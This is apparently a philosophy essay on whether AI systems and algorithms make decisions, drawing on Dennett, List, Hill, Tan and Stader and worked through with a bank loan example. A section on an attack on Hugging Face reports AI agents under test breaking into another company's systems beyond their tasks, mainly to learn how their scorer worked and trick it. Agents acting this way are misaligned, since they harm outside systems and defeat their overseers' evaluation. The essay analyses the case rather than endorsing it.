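Wong notes that sceptics regard talk of what AI systems do as a mere manner of speaking, like saying that volcanoes destroy villages or that detergent cleans stains. Such talk may be convenient even if no machine decides anything.

Dennett would reject the distinction. For him, anything "usefully and voluminously predictable from the intentional stance" is an intentional system by definition, so no further fact could make that description false.

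List treats the success of explaining a system as an agent as evidence that it is one, just as a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive. He also argues that a true description of a system's mechanism does not make it false to describe the system as an agent. A computer running a word processor is also a set of circuits with current flowing through them, and a person who keeps promises is also a collection of cells. So the fact that a program consists of calculations does not prove that it doesn't choose.

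This removes one reason for denying that machines are agents, but it does not show that any are. A driving licence is good evidence that someone can drive because people who cannot drive rarely get one. Similarly, the success of agent explanations is good evidence of agency only if they rarely succeed with things that are not agents, so much depends on how strict the comparison is. Semler (2025), in *On Artificial Moral Agency*, disagrees with List about the evidence, arguing that the language models and reinforcement-learning systems she considered have no mental states, whether one follows a view like Dennett's or requires genuine internal representations. One can therefore accept the intentional stance without accepting Martela's conclusion.

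Another doubt concerns consciousness. *The Pragmatist Approach to Ascribing Free Will to Artificial Intelligence*, a critique of List, cites studies in which people attributed free will to robots only if they assumed the robots were conscious. List prefers to define free will by what an outside observer can describe, and he expects most free agents to be conscious in practice. The studies are a problem for him if he wants to capture what people ordinarily mean by free will, but less of a problem for the claim that a system can choose, since they asked about free will and people may use "free will" and "choose" differently.

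### When behaviour and architecture disagree

Wong's own objection is that the two ways of investigating whether something is an agent can give different answers. The behavioural approach is to watch what it does, as a field biologist watches an unfamiliar animal. Dennett's stance and Turing's proposal to test a machine by conversation are both behavioural. The architectural approach is to look, as a physiologist would, for the internal organisation that makes agency possible. Philosophers and scientists who take this approach have variously required a faculty of reason, central control over the body's parts, or the self-maintenance typical of living things.

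People who judge agency only by behaviour attribute it too widely, while those who judge it by architecture tend to exclude anything built differently from us. Wong thinks the behavioural approach has a further problem. If we discovered that nothing inside a system could plausibly support agency, we would withdraw the attribution even if its behaviour had passed every test. For example, if the repayment agent turned out to send letters on a fixed timetable, and its apparent responses to borrowers had been coincidences, the bank would stop saying that the agent had decided to offer anyone a payment holiday.

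Wong applies both approaches to ChatGPT. In one study he cites, people who conversed with the language model GPT-4 took it for a human 54% of the time, compared with 67% for actual humans. ChatGPT's training rewards some outputs over others, which gives it goals in some sense. But its poor results on abstract puzzles such as the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus gave Wong reason for doubt. He argues that good general performance in humans depends on specific abilities like those the puzzles test, so their absence suggested that something else was producing ChatGPT's fluent conversation. Newer models do much better on the first version of the corpus, which removes his evidence of a missing ability but does not answer his question about what inside the system produces the behaviour.

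Dennett can reply that our own architecture looks no more promising. Humans consist of trillions of cells, each a "mindless mechanism", and nobody who examined the cells one at a time would expect them to add up to someone who votes. This is a good reply to anyone who rules out machines because of what they are made of, but it is less effective against the timetable example, which is about how the system is organised. List can accommodate that example more easily, because he offers a version on which successfully explaining a system as an agent is only evidence that it is one, and a discovery about the system's insides can outweigh that evidence.

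### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on computer-security tasks broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, although no person had chosen this step. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 700 agents took part, and that agents joined despite recognising that the attack was outside their assigned tasks. According to a summary by Greenblatt (2026), the most common motive in their written reasoning was to learn how the program scoring their work operated so that they could trick it. They mistakenly believed that this program would check whether they had obtained their answers in the intended way.

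The agents' mistake matters for the intentional stance. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had not set up any such check, so the actual scoring cannot explain why the agents worked so hard to get around one. Their belief that the check existed, together with their goal of getting a passing score, does explain it. The design stance helps less, because OpenAI had meant the agents to work in isolation from one another. The agents also had alternatives at the level List cares about. Some of those in contact with each other worked on solving their tasks as intended, and any of them could have stopped.

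It is harder to say whether the agents had causal control. Their written reasoning may have been partly rationalisation, and the investigators had so much material that they relied heavily on AI systems to analyse it, though they describe those systems as often unreliable. A more direct test would be to run similar agents in a sealed environment, tell some of them how the scoring works, and see whether that makes them less likely to attack. For now, the agents' coordinated pursuit of the same goal over several days is better evidence than anything a single agent wrote.

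On List's account, the agents probably did decide to attack Hugging Face, though his conditions do not settle whether this was one decision by a group or hundreds of separate ones. This conclusion is better supported than Martela's about the imaginary drone, because investigators could compare what these agents wrote with what they did. The people who built the agents did not choose this attack, so anyone who denies that the agents decided on it would have to say that hundreds of agents coordinated a break-in over several days without anyone or anything deciding on it.

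## Applying a rule and deciding a case

Nobody at OpenAI chose the attack on Hugging Face, but people did build the agents and give them their tasks. Perhaps the only decisions were the ones these people made beforehand. Hill (2018), in *Articulation of Decision Responsibility*, argues that a program only "implements decisions made elsewhere". If she is right, the bank's software has never refused a loan, and "the algorithm refused the loan" is a careless way of saying that the bank's staff refused it.

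### Hill's argument

Robin Hill, who teaches philosophy at the University of Wyoming, made a three-step argument in response to news stories about machines that make biased decisions.

1. The code fixes every output of a program.
2. People chose the code.
3. So people made the decision.

Hill describes a program as assigning values, evaluating expressions and jumping from one instruction to another. In her account, the code never leaves it a choice, even when the program generates "random" numbers, because it calculates those too. She sets quantum computers aside. People say, for example, that COMPAS, a program for estimating whether offenders will commit further crimes, decided that one offender was riskier than another. Hill would say that staff at Northpointe, the company behind it, selected and ranked factors in advance, and that these factors gave one offender the higher score.

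Hill considers three situations in which a program might seem to decide for itself. In one, a rule has consequences that nobody has worked out. A mortgage lender's criteria, for example, could together exclude certain neighbourhoods without any of its programmers noticing. She replies that the exclusion follows from criteria that people wrote, though she leaves open whether the programmers are responsible for such distant results.

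Trading programs can also interact in ways nobody expected. But someone decided beforehand that it made sense to sell a stock once it had lost a certain percentage of its value. The program applies this rule whatever the circumstances at the moment of the sale, so Hill attributes the decision to the designers.

Deep learning looks like a harder case for Hill, because nobody can see what conditions a trained network applies. She answers that the designers selected the inputs and matching outputs the network learned from. If they supplied no outputs, the program could only find patterns already in the data, and someone had planned to look for them.

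These replies show that people made decisions earlier, but not that people decided the particular case, because someone who chooses a rule does not decide everything that follows from it. If the credit manager sets the cutoff and later learns that the bank has refused her brother, the refusal follows from her rule and his file, but she did not decide to refuse him, since she didn't know he had applied. Similarly, the mortgage lender's staff may have been negligent about the excluded neighbourhoods without having decided to exclude them.

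### Three versions of the loan system

Hill's claim that people chose the code is more plausible for some programs than for others. Suppose the credit manager writes the whole rule herself: refuse anyone whose debt payments exceed 40% of their income. The claim fits this version well, because she has chosen both what to measure and where to set the limit.

Even here the manager may not have chosen everything. Her rule doesn't cover an applicant who is between jobs with no income this month, but the program still has to handle an income of zero. Developers who took part in *A Qualitative Study on the Implementation Design Decisions of Developers* (2023) described deciding entire specifications themselves when the requirements were incomplete. A programmer might therefore choose how to treat the zero without the manager knowing.

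If an AI assistant writes the program, nobody may have thought about the zero. According to *Decision-Oriented Programming with Aporia* (2026), people struggle to form concrete intentions when they use generative AI in place of other ways of designing software. The paper presents an assistant that asks the programmer to settle such questions and links each answer to the code.

Now suppose the bank fits a model to past loans. The simplest kind of model counts how many similar borrowers defaulted. The bank's records contain 1,000 borrowers with the same kind of job and income as the applicant, and 142 of them defaulted. The model therefore puts his risk at 14.2%, just under the cutoff of 1/7 (about 14.29%), and the bank approves him. People chose to predict default rather than, say, late payment, and they chose the records, the way of grouping borrowers and the cutoff. Nobody chose the 14.2%,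 which depends on what the 1,000 borrowers did, and those borrowers did not decide on his application.

In the third version, the model refits itself every night. On Monday night the software adds ten loans from the applicant's group that have just ended, four of them in default. The estimate rises to 146 out of 1,010, or about 14.5%. The bank would have lent to him on Monday, but it refuses him when he applies on Tuesday, although no member of staff did anything in between.

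| Version | What people chose | What nobody chose |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff written by the manager | What to measure, the cutoff, usually the treatment of odd cases | The verdict on this applicant |
| Model fitted once to past loans | The target (default), the data, the type of model, the cutoff | The weights (the numbers that determine how much each fact counts), the verdict |
| Model that refits every night | The target, the source of new data, the type of model, the cutoff, the update schedule | The latest batch of data, the current weights, the verdict |

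Hill would say that the designers of both fitted models selected the data or planned to look for patterns in it. But planning to look for patterns is different from choosing which ones to find, just as a minister who commissions a census does not decide how many people live in the country.

Her argument also depends on whether "the code" includes the weights. A fitted model's program needs the weights to produce a verdict on an applicant, so the code fixes the output only if it includes them. People chose the program, but they did not choose all of the weights. Hill could respond that the weights follow from a training procedure and data that people also chose. That is a fair description of a model fitted once to records that someone selected. It is less convincing for the nightly model, because the newest loans had not ended when the staff set up the procedure.

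In a follow-up, *Misnomer and Malgorithm* (2021), Hill separates the bare procedure, which she considers as free of prejudice as a can opener, from the whole product that people mean when they complain about "the algorithm". She lists the choices people make in such a product, including which features it uses, which data are selected, how results are ranked, and how an organisation interprets and applies them. The list fits all three loan systems, but people can make every choice on it without deciding this applicant's case.

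### An older dispute about learning programs

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener raised the same problem, warning that automation can leave designers without an effective understanding of how a machine reaches many of its conclusions. The computer scientist Arthur Samuel replied later that year that the intentions a machine seems to have are those of its programmer, or derive from them by rules the programmer specified (reproduced in Today in Science History, *Science Quotes by Arthur L. Samuel*).

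Samuel had himself written a program that learned to play checkers. It scored positions by adding up weighted features of the board, and it learned which features mattered and how to weight them by playing many games. Moor (1979) considers this a very clear case of a computer making a decision in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?*, since the program works out which moves are available, evaluates them and selects one. Samuel decided how the program would learn, but it would be odd to say that he also decided on each move, especially one he would not have found himself.

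Moor also answers the objection that people merely use computers to make decisions. Americans use a president to make decisions, and the president still makes them. Voters give the president the power to decide, not the ability to decide. Human choices at the start therefore don't rule out a later decision by something else, but they don't show that there is one either. Moor argues that the checkers program makes decisions because it evaluates and selects moves. Someone who thinks deciding requires an intention would not accept that as sufficient.

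He does not think computers make every decision that people attribute to them. A company might say that its computer decided on a 20% layoff when the computer only identified the 20% of employees with the least seniority. Hill's account is right about this case, because managers set both the number of jobs to cut and the principle for choosing them.

### Original and derivative decisions

Even if the program makes a decision, people may have made the more important one. *Moral Responsibility and Decision-making Computers* (Alrawashdeh, 2023) distinguishes original decisions, which require independent and often creative thinking, from derivative decisions, which implement original ones. For example, a sport's governing body makes original decisions when it writes the rules, and a referee makes derivative ones when applying them.

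Alrawashdeh's main example is a nurse who follows hospital guidelines to sort emergency patients into a queue. A woman in her early twenties arrives with chest pain. Her age and sex make heart trouble unlikely, so the nurse places her low in the queue, as the guidelines direct, and she has a heart attack while waiting. Alrawashdeh thinks it's possible that nobody is responsible, since even the best guidelines will leave some patients waiting too long. But if the guidelines were flawed, Alrawashdeh holds the people who wrote them responsible, provided the nurse applied them correctly and was acting in a legitimate role.

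She concludes that computers may make derivative decisions if these trace back to a person willing to take responsibility. She would not let them make original decisions, because she believes computers cannot be moral agents and that nobody would then be responsible.

Alrawashdeh and Hill both trace responsibility to people, but Alrawashdeh still regards the nurse's sorting as deciding. Her example is a reason to treat who is responsible and who decided as separate questions. The people who wrote the guidelines may be responsible for the woman's place in the queue, but they did not decide it, since they had never heard of her.

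It is hard to say whether a fitted model makes original or derivative decisions, and Alrawashdeh admits that the line is often blurry. The loan model's weights serve the bank's goal of avoiding defaults, so they look derivative. But a governing body writing rules would settle questions like how much a recent house move should count against an applicant. If the nightly model starts to mark down people who have just moved, the bank has acquired a new rule without anyone making an original decision.

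### What an official bound by a rule decides

If a program decides nothing because it only applies a rule, then a person who only applies a rule should decide nothing either. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, describes a police officer who may ticket drivers if and only if they exceed 55 miles per hour. She may determine how fast a car was going, but not what speed is unlawful or who should be excused. If her instructions were instead to "ensure safe driving", she would have to work out what should be done about each driver.

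The officer enforcing the speed limit mostly decides what is true. She has little left to decide about what to do, because the rule connects the speed to the ticket. Other rules leave more to the person applying them. An MIT OpenCourseWare handout on the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin contrasts a sergeant who must pick his most experienced soldiers with one who may pick any five. The first sergeant has a standard to follow, but he still has to judge who meets it. A loan officer told to refuse people with unstable incomes has to make the same kind of judgment, unlike one told to refuse everyone above 14.3%.

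But an official bound by an exact rule can still break it. Schauer points out that rules fit some cases badly, as when a minimum driving age of sixteen excludes some responsible fifteen-year-olds and admits some reckless adults. Someone who treats the age limit as a rule applies it even to the responsible fifteen-year-old. Making an exception whenever the limit's purpose calls for one means using it as a rule of thumb.

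Suppose the police officer stops a driver doing 70 and finds a passenger in labour. Her orders require a ticket, but she may now consider not writing it. If she does but still writes it, she has decided to stick to the rule. With an ordinary speeding driver, she may write the ticket as automatically as Al unlocks his office door. A speed camera would fine both drivers because it cannot detect the passenger or make an exception.

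The difference between a bound official and a simple program therefore appears mainly in cases that the rule fits badly. A bank that trains its officers never to look past the risk estimate has removed most of this difference, even without using software. Robillard (2017) similarly argues in *What the Present Debate About Autonomous Weapons is Getting Wrong* that it makes no moral difference whether software or an office building full of workers carries out a set of decision procedures.

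A person can also be bound by a rule he set himself. Williamson (2021), in *AI as Mediator*, imagines resolving to take an umbrella whenever the forecast on his phone gives more than a 30% chance of rain. One day the forecast is lower, so he leaves the umbrella at home and gets soaked. He says he delegated the final decision to the system behind the forecast but remains responsible because he chose the rule. He adds that he can check how well an explicit rule performs and improve it, which is hard to do with a hunch.

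Williamson, however, applies his rule himself and could ignore the phone if he saw black clouds outside. The credit manager also chose her rule, but she is not there when the software refuses an applicant and has no comparable chance to reconsider the rule in each case. It is therefore harder to describe her as deciding each time.

### Who may change the rule

Williamson can lower his cutoff to 20% whenever he likes, while the phone cannot. *Defining AI-Native Systems* (Tan, 2026) bases a definition of autonomy on this difference. The paper is about systems software, such as databases and programs that manage a computer's memory, but its terms also apply to the loan system.

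A decision point consists of a set of options, a criterion for evaluating them, and the information available. A decider is any mapping from the information to an option, so a person, a fixed rule and a neural network can all be deciders. Each decision has a binding time, the point at which its outcome becomes fixed. Tan arranges decisions into levels by binding time, and a choice at one level determines the options at the next.

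| Level | What a choice at this level fixes | In the loan system |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | What the system is for | Profitable lending within the law |
| Design | The main components, the information they use and the limits on them | Whether to estimate risk at all, and from which facts about applicants |
| Implementation | The program | A counting model or a neural network |
| Policy | The settings within that program | The weights and the 14.3% cutoff |
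| Runtime | A single application of the policy | The refusal of this applicant |

Tan then distinguishes between occupancy and revision authority. Occupancy concerns what makes the selection at a decision point, and revision authority concerns who may change the thing that makes it. The loan model occupies the runtime level, but if it cannot change its own weights or code, it has no revision authority. Tan therefore does not count it as autonomous, no matter how many applicants it refuses.

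On this definition, neither the manager's cutoff nor the model fitted once has any autonomy. The nightly model reaches the lowest grade, "self-tuning", because an automated process changes its weights within limits that people set. A "self-rewriting" system would also replace its own program, for instance by swapping the counting model for a neural network. Tan requires such a system to test every new program and to keep a fallback that involves no AI. A full self-rewriting system must also itself detect when adjusting the weights no longer helps. People keep control of the system's purpose at every grade.

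Hill is right about programs that make runtime selections but cannot revise anything above them. They only implement decisions made elsewhere. The manager's cutoff fits that description, but the nightly model does not, because nobody elsewhere selects the weights that take effect each morning. Tan also identifies a danger in systems like the nightly model. If the economy changes so much that the chosen facts no longer predict default, the model will keep adjusting its weights without any sign that the adjustments have stopped working.

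Tan's definition cannot settle whether a machine can decide, since even a thermostat decides under it. Tan also acknowledges that the boundaries between levels are partly a matter of convention. For example, changing the 14.3% is a policy revision if the number is in a settings file, but an implementation revision if a programmer wrote it into the code.

Another difficulty is that Tan defines revision authority by what a system is allowed to change but grades systems by what they can change without human help. The two differ if an agent allowed to adjust only the weights finds a way to rewrite the program. Anyone investigating the bank would want to know both what the agent could do and what it was allowed to do.

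The definition also leaves out the correction of individual cases. Tan treats runtime decisions as having tiny stakes and being over as soon as they are made, which suits software that clears items from memory thousands of times a second. But someone who is refused a loan can lose a house, and she may ask the bank to reconsider. The right to overturn her refusal might belong to a complaints officer who isn't allowed to change the weights, rather than to the engineer who maintains them.

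*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems. The AAM/5C Model* (2026) comes closer to covering her situation. It recommends that different parties propose, decide on and execute an act, and that every act be linked to a human who answers for it and to a written policy with a version number. The version number would matter a good deal with the nightly model, because the weights that led to her refusal may no longer be in use by the time she complains. Unless the bank has kept a copy of them, nobody can establish which rule it applied to her.

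## Arguments that calculation is never a decision

Someone could accept that nobody chose the nightly model's latest weights and still deny that the model decides. Hill's argument relies on the fact that people wrote the code, so it weakens as programs come to depend on things nobody chose. Other critics argue that calculating a result is a different kind of activity from deciding, no matter who wrote the program or whether it can rewrite itself. They disagree about what calculation lacks.

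### Judging and calculating

Stader (2024), in *Algorithms Don't Have A Future*, traces the contrast between judging and calculating to a 1971 essay by the political theorist Hannah Arendt. She wrote it after the leak of the Pentagon Papers, secret US government documents about the Vietnam War. Officials had attached percentages to the risks and returns of possible actions. Arendt wrote that they "did not judge; they calculated", and that a reader of their memos might think someone had let a computer loose in Southeast Asia. She thought human affairs were too unpredictable to explain by laws, as physicists explain nature.

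These officials were people who made decisions. Arendt objected to how they made them, and her objection doesn't show that machines make no decisions. The computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum applied her contrast to computers in *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976).

For Weizenbaum, deciding is a kind of computation that people can program a computer to do. He denies only that computers choose, because choosing requires judgement, which draws on experience and feeling and can compare things that have no common measure. Bergstra uses the words almost the other way round, since he calls picking from a menu a mere choice. So quoting either of them on whether computers "decide" is misleading without his definition.

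Weizenbaum also thinks that if the rules of a game were complete and consistent, two referees who saw the same situation could never disagree, and "judgment" would be the wrong word for what they did. Two loan officers with the same 12% estimate and the same 14.3% cutoff are in this position.

Heinz von Foerster, a physicist and a founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in machines and living things), made a similar point when he remarked that we can decide only the questions that are in principle undecidable. He used "undecidable" more loosely than logicians do. The rules of arithmetic already settle whether a long number is divisible by two, so someone who works it out only discovers the answer. When no such rules settle a question, people have to choose an answer, and von Foerster holds them responsible for it. In the loan case, arithmetic settles whether 12% is below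 14.3%, but not how heavily to weigh a family's home against the bank's profit.

The remark explains why comparing two numbers is a poor example of deciding, but not why a machine could never settle an open question. If nobody has considered how to treat applicants who have no income this month, the bank's program will still treat them in a way that no person chose and no bank rule required. A critic who denies that the program decided how to treat them must say what was missing for it to count as a decision.

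### Imagination and justification

In *Algorithmen entscheiden nichts* ("Algorithms decide nothing"), Beschorner and Krause (2021) say that algorithms lack fantasies, justifications and ideas of the good life, which they think only humans have. They also think it is misleading to say that algorithms "decide" or that cars drive "autonomously".

Imagination matters because a decision concerns a future the evidence does not fully describe. Suppose an applicant wants to open a bakery in a village that has never had one. The default model can compare her with past borrowers who had similar incomes. A loan officer can also picture the shop and the customers who now drive to the next town. This picture goes beyond the records and may be wrong, but the officer needs one to consider a kind of business the bank has never financed.

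The officer may have to justify her refusal to the applicant or her own manager, and either can challenge her reasons. She draws on an idea of the good life if she asks whether a village is better off with a bakery, a question she cannot answer from the bank's accounts.

Imagination and justification can occur separately. A man who buys a boat on impulse may vividly imagine sailing it but be unable to justify the purchase. A tax official may fully justify a ruling by citing a paragraph of the tax code, without imagining anything. Both would ordinarily count as having decided something, so it is doubtful that every decision needs both imagination and justification.

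### Algorithms as conditions of human decisions

*Algorithms Don't Make Decisions!* (2020), a blog post by Dwyer, argues that computation can never make a decision. Dwyer still treats algorithmic choices as political, because they shape the decisions people go on to make.

Suppose a housing office uses a program to sort 400 applications, and a caseworker reads twenty a day from the top. Families near the bottom wait nearly three weeks longer than those at the top, and by then the flats may be gone. Whether the program sorts by time on the waiting list or by number of children can therefore determine who gets a flat, even though on Dwyer's view the program decides nothing.

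Dwyer denies that a program has the capacity to decide, but the effect of the ranking is a matter of real authority. If the caseworker never reaches the last hundred files, the ranking has settled those cases, whether or not the program can decide anything. An official who says "a person made every decision" may be right about capacity and still leave out what matters most to these families, which is that the ranking settled their cases.

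*Algorithmic Reason* (Aradau and Blanke, 2022) gives an example of a prediction shaping a decision. The charity Save the Children worked with the Boston Consulting Group on a prototype for predicting how long a forced displacement will last and how many people it will affect. The prediction bears on whether to deliver water by truck or build a pipeline. According to Aradau and Blanke, the algorithm has taken over the task of distinguishing long crises from short ones. The charity still chooses between trucks and a pipeline, but if the algorithm predicts three months, anyone who wants a pipeline has to argue against that prediction.

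Aradau and Blanke use "algorithmic reason" for the way of thinking that makes such tools seem an obvious answer to very different problems, with the promise of more precise knowledge and more efficient decision-making. In their chapter on decision, they examine techniques including decision trees and neural networks, using Chicago police data on crime. In a decision tree, a program sorts each record by a series of questions, such as whether an incident happened at night. Each step, which programmers call a decision, only sends the record down one branch or another. The police still have to choose what to do where the program predicts a crime.

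Williamson also wants people to pay more attention to whoever commissioned the use of a system. But he is willing to say that he delegated a decision to his weather forecast, so this advice does not depend on denying that machines decide.

### Reckoning in place of judgement

Other critics are more concerned with what will happen to people than with the word "decision". Moser, den Hond and Lindebaum, in *Morality in the Age of Artificially Intelligent Algorithms*, fear that calculation will displace judgement and so impoverish morality, perhaps irreversibly. They call what computers do "reckoning", a term from the philosopher Brian Cantwell Smith. Judgement, as they define it, takes account of social and historical context and different possible outcomes, and requires imagination, reflection and empathy.

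They think that in reckoning, values can only be fixed inputs, like the 6,000 that the bank enters as the cost of a default, whereas a person exercising judgement may discover which values matter while considering the case. A loan officer reading a file might realise that the applicant would also lose her home if she defaulted, a loss that the 6,000 doesn't include. The officer can then question the figure, which stays fixed when the bank applies the default model and its cutoff.

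Their example is the COVID-19 pandemic. In some countries, they write, people kept questioning the data that went into the models and weighing the social and economic costs of each measure. In others, hospital capacity and changes in R (the average number of people each infected person infects) determined the measures. Governments in both groups still made decisions, so the example is about how much judgement went into them.

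Moser and colleagues allow that decisions may rest on judgement, on reckoning or on both, and that some just "happen", without reflection, so they do not claim that decisions always require judgement. They add that computers are said to make decisions when people treat the results of a calculation as decisions. This is close to the sociologist Niklas Luhmann's view that decisions are something observers attribute.

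Their fear is that if people in institutions come to equate reckoning with judgement, they may stop exercising judgement, and their moral norms will then develop without it. Researchers could test part of this prediction by giving unusual applications to loan officers who have followed risk scores for years and to officers who have not, and comparing how well the two groups handle them.

### Stader's correction

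Stader agrees that judgement and calculation are fundamentally different, but he thinks this is a reason to doubt that one can replace the other. A calculation has no purpose or meaning until someone judges what it is for. Someone could describe every step in a traffic light's program without understanding what a traffic light is.

People also make judgements when they build a program. Stader's example is a recipe that calls for a dash of salt. A cook learns how much to add from other cooks and from how the cake turns out. The designer of a cake-baking machine has to specify how much salt to add, when to add it, and where in the bowl. The designer uses judgement to make these choices, and the machine then applies them to every cake. Stader makes the same point about neural networks that look for patterns in unlabelled data, since people still clean the data, choose settings such as the number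 of groups, and interpret the resulting groups.

The cover of Aradau and Blanke's book is a small example. They and a colleague used a model to generate images from phrases in the book, rejected the many versions that showed "self" and "other" as male figures, and settled on a style. The model produced the pictures, but people had to recognize that some were wrong for this book.

Stader concludes that people can use the outputs of algorithms only in a "prejudiced" way. Following Arendt and the philosopher Hans-Georg Gadamer, he uses "prejudice" to mean an earlier judgement that people rely on without making it again, and he thinks nobody could get through a day without many of them. The bank's 6,000 is a prejudice in this sense, because someone once judged it a fair estimate of the cost of a default and every later refusal relies on that judgement. The danger is that people may forget that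 anyone made such a judgement.

Stader therefore disagrees with Arendt about her own example. She thought the officials had calculated when they should have judged, whereas he thinks they judged badly when they took their calculations to be an adequate picture of the war. He also rejects Weizenbaum's idea of a move from judgement to calculation, because he thinks calculation always depends on judgement. The change, in his view, is in how far people's judgement reaches and how easily others can see and question it.

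Stader therefore wants a system's makers to disclose the judgements they built into it and the data they selected, but not necessarily all of its technical workings. His example is Delphi, a research system that produced moral verdicts and was trained on 1.7 million judgements by paid online workers. When he asked whether he could kill a tyrant, the answer was that this was wrong. When he wrote "Tyrant" with a capital T, the answer was that it was okay. Delphi's makers reported that it predicted the workers' judgements correctly in 92.8% of new cases. But Stader found no information on who the workers were or whether they represented anyone else, so a user can't tell whose moral views Delphi was predicting.

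Stader's argument against replacement is weaker than his account of where judgement enters. Things that differ in nature can still replace each other, as cars replaced horses for most journeys. If the bank removes its loan officers, people's judgements remain in the choice of data and the 6,000, but nobody exercises judgement about the baker's application. Moser and colleagues worry about this. They can be right that less and less judgement concerns the person whose case it is, even if Stader is right that calculation always depends on judgement somewhere.

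### The argument the critics share

Despite their differences, these critics supply most of the material for a single argument.

1. Deciding what to do requires judgement, which means relating a case to purposes, imagining what may follow, and having reasons.
2. A calculation only turns inputs into outputs, and it has no purposes, imagined future or reasons of its own.
3. So no calculation is a decision.
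4. Automated systems only calculate.
5. So no automated system decides.

Few of these writers would accept every line of the argument. Weizenbaum would replace "deciding" with "choosing", and Moser and colleagues do not accept the first premise for all decisions. *Old Facts, New Beginnings* (2021) contrasts algorithms with judgement, the plurality of people and their ability to begin something new, three central elements of Arendt's thought. Yet it also says that algorithms make more and more of society's decisions. One can therefore accept the contrast between judgement and calculation while rejecting the conclusion that calculation is never a decision.

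The argument fails without its fourth premise, that calculation is all an automated system does, so the critics have to show that this is true. A person can make a promise by vibrating her vocal cords, even though the vibration is not itself a promise. Likewise, an officer who adds up an applicant's expenses on paper may go on to make a decision, although the sum is not that decision. So even if no calculation is a decision, something that calculates could still decide.

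Stader's best support for this premise concerns time. He argues that people judge against a past they have inherited and look towards a future they regard as open, while an algorithm only runs again on different data, and each run is complete in itself. This describes the default model well. Stader would say the same of the nightly model, because its Tuesday run only processes another set of records.

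This is less obviously true of the repayment agent, which keeps notes on what a borrower wrote in January and makes plans for instalments due in March. Stader anticipates part of this objection by saying that a network's memory works only as a factor in its present state. But a person's memories also affect what she does only through the present state of her brain. Stader therefore has to explain why her memories count as a past and the agent's notes only as data. His answer is that she lives in a world that means something to her. If that is the difference, his argument from time depends on an argument about meaning.

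### Routine decisions

The first premise, like the requirement that a decider first feel unsettled, seems to exclude many routine human decisions. A town-hall clerk who renews a parking permit after checking the address and the fee doesn't imagine a future or weigh reasons. Most people would still say that she, or at least the town hall, decided to renew it.

Critics could reply that the council made the only decision when it wrote the rule. But by that reasoning the clerk, like the software, makes no decision, and neither does a police officer who only enforces a speed limit.

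A better reply, from Stader, draws on Immanuel Kant's account of judgement. Kant distinguishes determining judgement, which brings a case under a rule already known, from reflecting judgement, which starts from the case and looks for something general that fits it. Stader illustrates the first with a football referee who must judge whether a player handled the ball on purpose or was only protecting himself. No rule book, however detailed, can make this judgement for the referee.

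The clerk has the same ability, even if she rarely notices it. If a man applies who lives on a houseboat and moves it between two moorings, only one of which is in the zone, she may have to think about what the permits are for to work out whether he is a resident. A program that looks up addresses in a table would only return "not found". She also uses this ability on an ordinary day, when she sees that nothing about the form is unusual.

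This reply still counts the clerk as deciding, but it changes the premise from what goes on in her mind when she stamps a form to what she could do if the case required it. A machine that handles routine cases mechanically might have a similar ability, so critics would have to test each kind of system with cases like the houseboat. The lookup table would fail. A language model could probably discuss the moorings at length, and critics would then have to ask whether it has reasons or only produces text that states them.

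### Justifications from language models

Delphi gave verdicts without reasons, and Stader thought it had none to give, only data and statistics. Today's language models readily supply reasons. If the repayment agent refuses a borrower a payment holiday, it can write a justification, such as that he still has 3,000 in savings.

An agent can state a reason for refusing a loan without having refused for that reason. Suppose a bank's agent cites the borrower's savings, and the bank reruns the case with the savings set to zero and nothing else changed. If the agent still refuses but now cites the borrower's age, the savings were probably not why it refused. The rationalisations that Esakkiraja and colleagues observed make this a real worry. But Moser and colleagues accept that people, too, often justify decisions only after making them, so a late justification can't by itself show that nobody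 decided.

If instead the agent grants the holiday once the savings are gone, its refusal did depend on them. This still doesn't show that the agent had a reason to refuse, because the default model would pass the same test. If the bank lowers an applicant's income in the file, the estimated risk may rise above the cutoff, but hardly anyone would say that the model had a reason to refuse him. Someone who has a reason also recognises that it counts in favour of what she does, and can find out that it was a bad one. If the borrower writes back that the 3,000 is a deposit held by his landlord, a person who refused because of the savings should reconsider or find another reason. A capable agent might do this too.

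The critics' strongest answer is that the agent has no stake in the outcome. It responds to sentences about savings, but repayment is the bank's purpose, and whether the borrower keeps his home makes no difference to the agent. On Stader's view, meaning and purpose belong to beings who live in a changing world with others. A system without such a life could therefore produce the right justification every time and still have no reason of its own.

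Critics can argue that a decision requires something to matter to whoever makes it. This argument does not depend on how well the machine performs, so better models would not refute it. But it is no longer an argument about calculation, and critics would have to defend the requirement separately. Employees also pose a problem for it. A loan officer may care nothing for the bank's purpose, which is profit, and still refuse people for reasons. Critics can reply that she has adopted that purpose, if only to keep her salary, and that she could resign over a policy she found cruel. Language models sometimes refuse instructions too, but their developers train them to do so, and a refusal alone doesn't show that anything matters to them.

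## Formal authority, real authority and control of the options

A loan officer who cares nothing for the bank's profits can still control who gets its loans. A program could do the same, even if the critics are right that nothing matters to it. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, give an economic model of how someone can have this kind of control, which they call real authority, without the formal right to decide. They observe that shareholders have limited control over their board, top executives may dominate the board, and those executives often rubber-stamp whatever the divisions propose.

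### A manager and an analyst

Suppose a bank branch can make one large business loan this month. An analyst investigates the applicants and proposes one, and the branch manager can accept the proposal or pick another. The applicants look alike until someone investigates them, and lending to at least one would be so disastrous that neither the manager nor the analyst would pick blindly.

In Aghion and Tirole's model, the manager learns what she needs to know about the candidates with probability *E*, and the analyst with probability *e*. The analyst's preferences differ somewhat from hers, since he may favour a borrower who makes his job easier or helps his career. The outcome depends on who is informed.

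- If the manager is informed, she picks the loan she prefers, whatever he proposes.
- If only the analyst is informed, she accepts his proposal, because she can expect to gain something from it and choosing for herself would risk a disaster.
- If neither is informed, the branch makes no loan.

With *E* = 0.2 and *e* = 0.9, the manager settles 20% of cases and the analyst settles 72% (0.8 × 0.9). The remaining 8% (0.8 × 0.1) have no informed proposal. The manager has formal authority over every loan but real authority over only 20% of them.

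Write *B* for what the manager's preferred loan earns, and α for the fraction of *B* that the analyst's preferred loan earns on average. Leaving aside the cost of her own effort, the manager can expect

*EB* + (1 − *E*)*e*α*B*.

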